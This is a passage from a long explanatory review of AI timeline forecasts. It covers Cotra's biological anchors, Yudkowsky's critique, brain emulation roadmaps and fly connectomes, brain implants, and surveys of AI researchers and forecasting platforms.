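| Network, lessons of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2066 | 2038 |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

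The factor of 2.5 is the approximate product of three yearly factors in Cotra's forecast. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, which multiplies what a dollar buys by about 1.3 a year. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, another factor of about 1.3. After a rapid rise up to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, a factor of 1.4. Cotra also assumed that prices would stop falling after a millionfold improvement and that spending would stop growing at 1% of the largest country's economy. The simple calculation ignores these limits, so its latest dates are too early.

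Her full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by very early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other methods by then.

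Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at 15%. The main reason was that she had lowered the bar. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do nearly all the work of a scientist, but by 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting AI researchers could quickly build the rest. She also thought that this work might need only short lessons. Another correction was simpler, as she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by almost a factor of ten. At 2.5 times a year, that alone is worth two and a half years. (Her calculation of November 2026 belongs to the dispute over superintelligence in 2027.)

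### How Cotra's inputs compare with what happened

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's assumptions with later measurements, using an analysis based on data from Epoch AI. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, so she had more or less predicted giant data centres. She had not accounted for companies running training for longer. Her worst mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200% a year.

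Cotra had relied mainly on one study of programs that recognise images. In that study, a program in 2019 needed 1/44 as much computing as one in 2012 to do equally well, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because many researchers compete on narrow tasks with clear scores, and general ability seemed a less convenient target. But the image task was old, and researchers had already made the easy gains on it. Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

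Altogether, effective computing grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Astral Codex Ten gives the expected factor as 3.6, higher than the long-run 2.5, presumably because Cotra expected that rapid rise in spending before 2025. The faster growth moves the date for the anchor with the most weight from 2049 to 2032, as the last column of the table shows. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms each year would alone bring it to 2036, with her long-run assumptions about prices and spending unchanged. A later and more elaborate version of Cotra's model gave 2030 when the analyst put in the measured rates.

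These new dates are uncertain too. Nobody can multiply spending every year for long, and Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the American economy is now about $300 billion for a single training run. If growth slows in the next few years, the dates for the more demanding anchors will move back towards her original dates. At the actual rate of growth, the date for the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%, was about 2025, and no AI since then has had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution.

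Cotra's model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. One reason is that she treated the rates of progress as known. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, had pointed this out before the rates were clear. If she had given algorithmic progress as wide a range as she gave the anchors, her forecast would have put a much higher probability on an early date.

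### Yudkowsky's case that the brain does not constrain the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation with Moravec and others, argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have, which one can plot on a graph;
- how much they know about building minds, which is much harder to measure;
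- how much computing a given level of knowledge requires, about which people know almost nothing.

Ignorance of any one of these is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

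He argued that the brain doesn't supply the missing number, because a computer would use its operations very differently. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps one after another. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but no one concludes from this that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computing than the brain uses, though someone who understood very little might need vastly more.

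His account of Moravec is unfair. The imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI in about 2010, when the first supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain. The real Moravec, according to his own history of his forecasts, was by then expecting affordable hardware between 2020 and 2030. The criticism of the method doesn't depend on this, however, and it applies to Cotra's report too. Her anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, a factor of ten trillion, so it is hard to claim that we know from the brain how much computation AI would need.

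Cotra's defenders answered that a wide range is still better than none. Her model also accounts for growing knowledge by including better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed every year. The report shows that the necessary computing would be centuries away only if growth were very slow or the requirement exceeded even the evolution anchor.

Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 partly because researchers would look for a fundamentally new approach if the existing one was going to take that long. Astral Codex Ten notes that no such change has happened. Systems have improved fairly smoothly with more computing and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Her main error was to underestimate the speed, and her central date now looks too late, as Yudkowsky said it would.

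Uncertainty about the brain matters less when growth is faster. At 2.5 times a year, Cotra's anchors spread the possible dates over 33 years, from 2033 to 2066. At 10.7 times a year, they spread them over 13 years, from 2025 to 2038. While growth is that fast, an error of a factor of a thousand in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the date by only three years. The forecast then depends far more on how long companies can keep increasing their spending and improving their algorithms, neither of which depends on the brain.

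## Forecasts for brain emulation and human–machine hybrids

Forecasts for brain emulation and hybrid minds depend on progress in microscopy, surgery and clinical trials as well as the price of computing, because researchers have to work with brain tissue to copy a brain or connect a machine to one.

### What an emulation needs

An emulation has to reproduce the processes inside a brain, not just imitate its owner's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the real memory or report that it had none.

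Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, divided the work into three parts:

1. To scan a brain, researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The workshop thought they would need to see details about 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick.
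2. To interpret the scan, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its connections with other neurons (synapses), and estimates how each one behaves.
3. To run the model, a computer has to hold all of it in memory and update it many times a second. A simulated body and surroundings add comparatively little.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulating a brain requires only an accurate inventory of its parts and rules for how each part affects its neighbours, not an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. If they are right, emulation avoids much of Paul Allen's complexity brake. But researchers still have to discover the rules, which images of dead tissue don't reveal directly.

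### How the roadmap turned detail into dates

Nobody knows how detailed a brain emulation has to be, so Sandberg and Bostrom made a separate estimate for each level of detail. At one level, the model divides neurons into short segments and follows the electrical currents in each. A human brain would need about 10¹⁵ segments, each updated ten thousand times a second at about a thousand operations per update, for a total of about 10²² operations a second.

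They then worked out when $1 million would buy that much computing. If prices followed the trend for supercomputers, a dollar would buy ten times as much computing every 3.7 years, but on the trend for ordinary computers this would take 6.4 years. The two trends give the earliest and latest year in each range below. A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 years on the ordinary computer trend.

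| What the model represents | Operations a second | Date with $1 million | Date with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| Electrical currents inside neurons | 10²² | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| Currents and chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |
| Currents, chemicals and proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 | 2037–2074 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 | 2100–2182 |

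Most people at the workshop expected one of the first three levels to be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before 2050 if simulating electrical currents is enough. On the slower trend, this holds only with the larger budget, and the projected date is then just one year before 2050.

Prices have since fallen at a rate between the two trends. At the price of the Nvidia card released in 2022, $1 million buys about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly 70 times what the slower trend predicted for that year but less than a hundredth of what the faster trend predicted.

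All these dates assume that somebody has already scanned and interpreted a brain. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many connections as a human one, so by the roadmap's figures $1 million should have bought the hardware for the simplest kind of mouse emulation by 2023 at the latest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern AI chip is fast enough, and eight have enough memory. Nobody has emulated a mouse because the data needed to build the model doesn't exist yet.

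### Sandberg's simulation of the uncertainties

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to allow for all three requirements at once by having a program generate 100,000 possible futures. For each one, the program randomly picked a level of detail for the emulation, usually close to electrical currents, along with a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a future course for computing prices. It also picked a year within the next three decades for serious work on scanning whole brains to begin. It then allowed about ten years for the scanning and a much more uncertain time for the interpretation. Emulation arrived when the last of the three requirements was ready.

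Among the futures in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and only 2.4% of the dates fell before 2040. Sandberg also tried other assumptions about computing prices and got very different results.

| Assumption about computing prices | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of the dates | Futures in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress levels off, newer price data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
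| Progress levels off, older price data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential progress | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The medians leave out the futures in which emulation never arrives, which makes the first two look more optimistic than they are. With the older price data, just over half of the futures had no emulation, so a median that counted all of them would be "never". With the newer data, it would be in the early 2070s. Sandberg warned against taking the 20% seriously as an estimate and described the inputs in general as his own guesses.

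In *Computing cost floor soon*, Robin Hanson mainly objected that Sandberg's curves made the price of computing approach a minimum by about 2040. The steady exponential version has no such minimum but gives a much later date, because it follows the slow long-run trend in prices and does not reflect the faster progress after 2000. So removing the minimum would bring the date forward only if prices also kept falling quickly.

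How much warning people would get also depends on which requirement arrives last. Hardware came last in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware comes last, emulated animals should appear years before emulated people. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow a long period without visible progress, and there might already be enough computing power to run thousands of emulations, or a few very fast. The state of mouse research makes it look more likely than it did in 2014 that neuroscience will come last, unless an emulation needs much more chemical detail than most of the workshop expected.

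### From the worm to the human brain

In 1986 biologists published the first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published on 3 September 2026, describes the largest so far, a complete map of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

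The largest complete map therefore grew about 550-fold in forty years, doubling every 4.4 years. The table extends that rate and two faster ones to the mouse and the human. The table also gives the cost at $100 a neuron, roughly what recent work on young zebrafish has cost.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Compared with the brain before | | 420 times | 1,230 times |
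| Cost at $100 a neuron | $17 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Complete map, doubling every 4.4 years | 2026 | 2064 | 2109 |
| Complete map, doubling every 2 years | 2026 | 2043 | 2064 |
| Complete map, doubling every year | 2026 | 2035 | 2045 |

These dates are for the map alone. Neuron counts also understate how much tissue must be scanned. By volume, a mouse brain is about 5,000 times as large as a fly's, and a human brain is about 3,000 times as large as a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025, though compression could reduce this a hundredfold.

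Researchers have so far mapped only small samples of mammal brains. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the neurons' long output fibres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

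Interpretation also gets harder in larger brains. In a worm or a young fish, researchers can record activity across much of the nervous system and adjust a model until it behaves the same way. In mice, they can record about a million neurons at once, but only near the brain's surface, because light scatters too much in deeper tissue. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), a study of whether emulation was plausible by 2063, named tiny probes for collecting such data as one of the two greatest uncertainties. Without such probes, researchers would have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then hope that the same rules apply to mammals.

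### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly, and its chief executive appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company's model covers more than 125,000 neurons and controls a simulated body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest, describing the fly as a work in progress that built directly on other laboratories' maps and models.

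The wiring diagram shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not their strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how Shiu and colleagues built a model without this information in 2024. They gave every neuron the same properties, set the strength of each connection according to its number of synapses, and adjusted one overall constant by trial and error. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that control feeding became active. The success of such a crude model suggests that much of what a fly does is fixed by its wiring.

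That is less encouraging for human emulation than it sounds. Mineault pointed out that wiring is very similar from one fly to another, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. M2now's *Flies In The Machine* noted that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories because its connections never change. Zanichelli and colleagues require changing connections even for a "minimal brain emulation", so by their standard Eon's fly is a simulation rather than an emulation.

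After the male fly map came out in September, hobbyists connected it to video games. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not use the fly's own circuits for every step from sensing to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one track and could not play others.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. If that includes mapping all 70 million neurons, the size of the largest brain map would have to double about every three months. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put a human emulation "a few decades away", which is more consistent with progress so far.

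### What the builders of brain implants have predicted

Hybrid forecasts usually concern implants that connect the brain to a computer. The journalist Ashlee Vance describes "the Merge", a Silicon Valley term, as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one (Vance, in *The Merge*). Sam Altman reported in a 2017 essay, also titled *The Merge*, that most guesses about the year fell between 2025 and 2075. That range is too wide, and too dependent on other people's guesses, to be much of a forecast, but builders of implants have also made claims that can be checked.

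| Year and speaker | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Elon Musk of Neuralink | A product for severe brain injuries in about four years | First human implant in January 2024, still in trials |
| 2017, Musk | Use by people without disabilities in eight to ten years (2025–2027) | Trials are for people with paralysis or speech loss |
| 2025, Neuralink | More than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028 | The first recipient's implant had 1,024 |

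The first person to receive a Neuralink implant was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement, and he can now move a cursor by intending to. In July 2026 the company showed a participant steering a wheelchair in the same way, though its devices are still in clinical testing, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese overview of the company. Myle reported in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that another trial turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words. In January 2026, Neuralink reported having 21 people in its trials.

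These devices help their users a great deal but do very little of their thinking for them. Arbaugh's implant transmits his intentions to a computer, which he then uses much as anyone else would, although Vance writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". The implant has 1,024 electrodes, one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

Channel counts have grown slowly. Researchers began long-term human trials of the Utah array, which has 96 electrodes, in 2004. Growth from 96 to 1,024 channels by 2024 amounts to doubling about every six years, and at that rate a single implant would reach a million channels in the early 2080s. If Neuralink reaches 25,000 in 2028 and continues at that faster growth rate, it would pass a million around 2033. The next two years should give a fairly good idea of which trend will hold.

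More channels might not help a healthy person much. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Arbaugh had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for someone using a mouse. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people make decisions and express thoughts at only about 10 bits a second by any means, so Musk could communicate as fast by telephone as through an implant. Their figure comes from deliberate actions such as typing, speaking and playing games. An implant might carry things people can't express in those ways, such as mental images or half-formed ideas, but nobody has shown that this would help anyone think better.

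Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 and hopes to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Its founders said that brain interfaces would need several orders of magnitude more bandwidth and would also have to be much less invasive. The merger Kurzweil forecasts for 2045 would depend on tiny robots, not yet invented, that enter the brain through its blood vessels and link it to computers elsewhere. He expects these robots in the 2030s.

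### Whether the hybrid transition has already begun

In the same 2017 essay, Altman wrote that the merge had started some years earlier, because phones already directed what people did and search engines shaped what they thought. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a philosophical case for something like this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined a man with memory loss who writes everything in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what he finds, so it does for him what memory does for others. An AI assistant on a phone may soon meet the same conditions for many people, if it doesn't already.

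The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that an object can constantly affect someone's thinking without being part of it. Vance takes a similar view in practice when he contrasts people who use AI through chat windows with those who have implants. But if a screen and a wire through the skull carry the same information at the same speed, it seems arbitrary to say that only the wire makes a hybrid mind.

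If ordinary use of tools is enough to make someone a human–machine hybrid, there is no date left to forecast. A supporter of this view could say that the transition began with writing, the pocket calculator, the smartphone or the chatbot, and no measurement would settle which, because people came to depend on each of them gradually. Asking when hybrids will surpass unaided people does not help either, because anyone with a calculator already does so at arithmetic. The view may well be an accurate description of how people live, but no future event could prove it wrong.

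A forecaster could choose a narrower event, such as the first time healthy people with implants clearly outperform healthy people with keyboards at difficult intellectual work when both groups use the same AI system. That event would have a date, and it would show that the closer connection to the AI helped. Researchers would also have to test the AI system by itself. If it did just as well without a human partner, as chess programs now do, then an electronic mind would have overtaken people with or without the implant.

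### Whether AI would speed these routes up or overtake them

AI is already helping with both routes. Most of the cost of large brain maps has come from checking automatic tracings of neurons by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an AI system, PATHFINDER, that made this work 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the full cost of $100 per neuron fell by that factor, mapping a human brain would cost about $100 billion instead of $8.6 trillion. AI also turns the signals from speech implants into words, so better software can improve a device without another operation.

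Some of the remaining work is harder to speed up. Microscopes need time to photograph tissue, and surgeons have to follow patients for years to learn whether an implant is safe. Suppose brain emulation would arrive in 2064 at the present pace, but AI surpasses human researchers in 2030 and does the remaining 34 years of work ten times faster. Emulation would then arrive in 2033. If ten of those 34 years were physical work that could not be sped up, it would arrive in 2042.

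Sandberg and Bostrom said they estimated dates partly because of the risk that AI would overtake emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, explains that its writer took up the subject mainly in the hope that emulated brains could help make advanced AI safe, but is now less sure of this because AI is developing so quickly. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, treats whether emulation could arrive in time and whether it would then make any difference as separate questions. Emulation might still be valuable after superintelligence arrives, for instance to people who want to live longer, but emulated minds would not be the first to surpass ours.

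Musk has presented brain implants as a way for people to keep up with AI, but they would have to be ready in time. Emulations and implants would be more likely to come first if governments held back AI for several decades while allowing neuroscience to continue. But researchers would then have to trace neurons and decode brain signals with weaker AI tools, so the restrictions would probably delay emulations and implants too.

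## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting crowds

Each forecast described so far depends on the views of one person or a small team about growth, chips or brains. Surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, and forecasting platforms do the same with people who forecast as a hobby or a job. Averaging many answers cancels out individual mistakes, but it keeps any mistake that most of the group share.

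### How the largest surveys work

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the longest-running series of these surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, her team invited researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 20,000 received the invitation and 2,778 took part (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

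The response rate was about 15%, and the people who didn't answer might think differently from those who did. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team sent many reminders and paid people to take part. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that it would not attract mainly people worried about AI. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were still less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

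Grace's team defined human-level AI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to estimate when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone chose to do it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. That assumption arguably excludes a deliberate halt to AI research. But Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

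Half of the 2023 respondents named the years by which they thought human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points, which the team combined as follows:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, to estimate the chance that person would give for every other year.
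2. For each year, they took the average of everyone's chances.
3. They reported the year in which this average reached 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined each step. The first step uses curves called gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the resulting curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors made little difference to the overall result.

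The second step matters much more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The median is 20%, but the average is 40%, so averaging lets one confident person double the group's forecast. Averaging the years would be far worse. In 2023 the median answer for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 20 years, but the average was 1,310 years because a few people gave enormous numbers.

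### From Michie's poll to a median of 2047

In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They were right that it would not arrive before 2022, and they were far more cautious than Simon, or than Minsky in *Life* magazine.

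In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than Grace's. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and might have been predisposed to expect it early.

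Grace's first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), avoided this because it went to everyone who had published at two major machine-learning conferences. It also set a stricter threshold, under which machines had to surpass humans at every task. In 2019 another team put a similar question to researchers and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

| Year of survey | What machines must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
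|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Something like human-level intelligence | Most said 2022 or later |
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task people do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, so researchers were not simply repeating that human-level AI was 45 years away. But the 2019 team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, which shows how much these dates can vary by chance.

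Then the median fell by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, which was too large a change to be a sampling accident. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, and the public began to argue about the dangers of AI. Grace's team had also tripled the number of conferences and journals from which it drew researchers, but those from the new ones held similar views to the rest.

Still, the researchers' views changed less than the shift in the median suggests. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 but doesn't reach 80% until 2110. A straight line between those points gives about 56% for 2060, and the true figure is probably a few points higher because the curve bends. In 2022 the researchers had given 50% for 2060. The curve is so flat there that the median moved a long way when the average researcher became only somewhat more confident.

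Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds both covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a good history essay, and on average the forecast dates moved only one year earlier. For 11 tasks, the date moved later. Since 2016, the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks included in all three rounds had moved later, even though the date for human-level AI had moved 14 years earlier. Part of the explanation may be that Grace's team kept tasks on the list after AI could arguably do them. Someone who still thinks such a task is two years away will give a later date in each new survey. But it seems unlikely that many researchers worked out the date for human-level AI by adding up the tasks that remained.

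The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports answers from 2024. Its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Adamczewski's study, the most detailed on how wording affects the answers, uses the 2023 round.

### Every task in 2047, every job in 2116

In 2023 Grace's team asked a separate group of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. In the 2022 survey it was 2164.

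This makes little sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation of jobs should come no later than human-level AI. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions. But Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

The middle answers, as Adamczewski tabulated them, show a second effect as well.

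| Question | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task said in 20 years. Those who were asked for the probability at a given time said 30% in 20 years and 50% in 40 years. Reversing the question therefore moved the median from 2043 to 2063. Grace's team had seen the same pattern in 2016 and 2022.

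Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap between tasks and jobs is so large. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, say the later date depends on businesses adopting the technology. But both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so adoption could explain the gap only if respondents ignored that instruction, as some may have.

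The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for the automation of every job, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had the hardest cases in mind, while nobody had to think of the hardest task before giving a date for every task. If this explains the difference, people answering about jobs took the word "every" more seriously. But a date that depends on the occupation hardest to automate is weak evidence of when machines will overtake people at most intellectual work.

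Researchers were also oddly cautious about whether AI could do their own jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Yet the median respondent to the question about tasks gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do every task by then.

These results suggest that most respondents had no settled date and formed one when they saw the question. If so, the median of 2047 depends partly on the wording, and the survey alone can't show whether 2047 is too early or 2116 too late. Changes between rounds are more trustworthy because the wording stayed the same. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

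Adamczewski proposed combining the answers about tasks and jobs, and using the median for each year instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had little confidence that the median is better than the average, so 2073 is more another defensible reading of the same data than a correction to 2047. He also recommended always showing how much researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. Journalists have mostly reported the date for tasks alone.

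Human-level AI in Grace's sense need not be far above human ability, so the surveys also covered what might follow it. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Respondents also considered the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right.

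### Metaculus and its definition of general AI

Researchers fill in a survey once, but on the forecasting platform Metaculus anyone can make a forecast and change it at any time. The site combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes a median and the range covering the middle half of the probability. Its best-known question on this subject, which Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote, has attracted about 1,900 forecasters. A copy of the terms appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. One unified system must be able to do all of the following:

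- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it and can send text, images and sound;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment;
- answer at least 90% of questions correctly on average in a large examination of academic and professional knowledge, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

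People can check whether a system meets such terms, but the terms are a poor measure of the transition. A system could do original science better than any scientist and still fail because it can't build the car, while another could meet all four conditions without being able to do most jobs.

The table shows how the forecast has moved.

| When | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
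| About February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Autumn 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The crowd's median forecast moved more than three years later during 2025 and was still April 2033 in February 2026, according to a page saved by Longterm Wiki. It has since returned nearly to where it began. The late end of the range has changed more overall, from 2045 to 2036, as forecasters became much less likely to think that general AI might take another two decades.

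Anthony (2020) wrote an easier question about "weakly general" AI that doesn't require a robot. A system must pass a less demanding Turing test, do well on a language test and on school mathematics, and learn to play an old video game. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027. Forecasters on another question expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a middle range of 8 to 117 months.

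Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken literally, the crowd expects superintelligence to arrive before a machine that can pass the Turing test and build a model car. Adding medians is a rough method, and fewer than a fifth as many people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, "the Metaculus date" depends on which of several questions is quoted, and their answers differ considerably.

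### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tests whether people with good forecasting records do better than experts on the subject. It recruits "superforecasters", whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines by their results in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly about world politics. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on long-term dangers to humanity that also rewarded participants for persuading one another.

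The tournament included a question on when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and about 20% by 2050. Among the experts, who included specialists in other dangers as well as AI, the medians were 3% and about 45%. The two groups still disagreed about 2050 after the tournament's discussions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance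 of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

One such error could be bad luck, but similar errors on several tests suggest that both groups underestimated the pace. Because the groups had equal overall scores, the tournament gives no good reason to prefer one group's date for AGI to the other's.

### The continuing expert panel

In June 2025 the institute began asking a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

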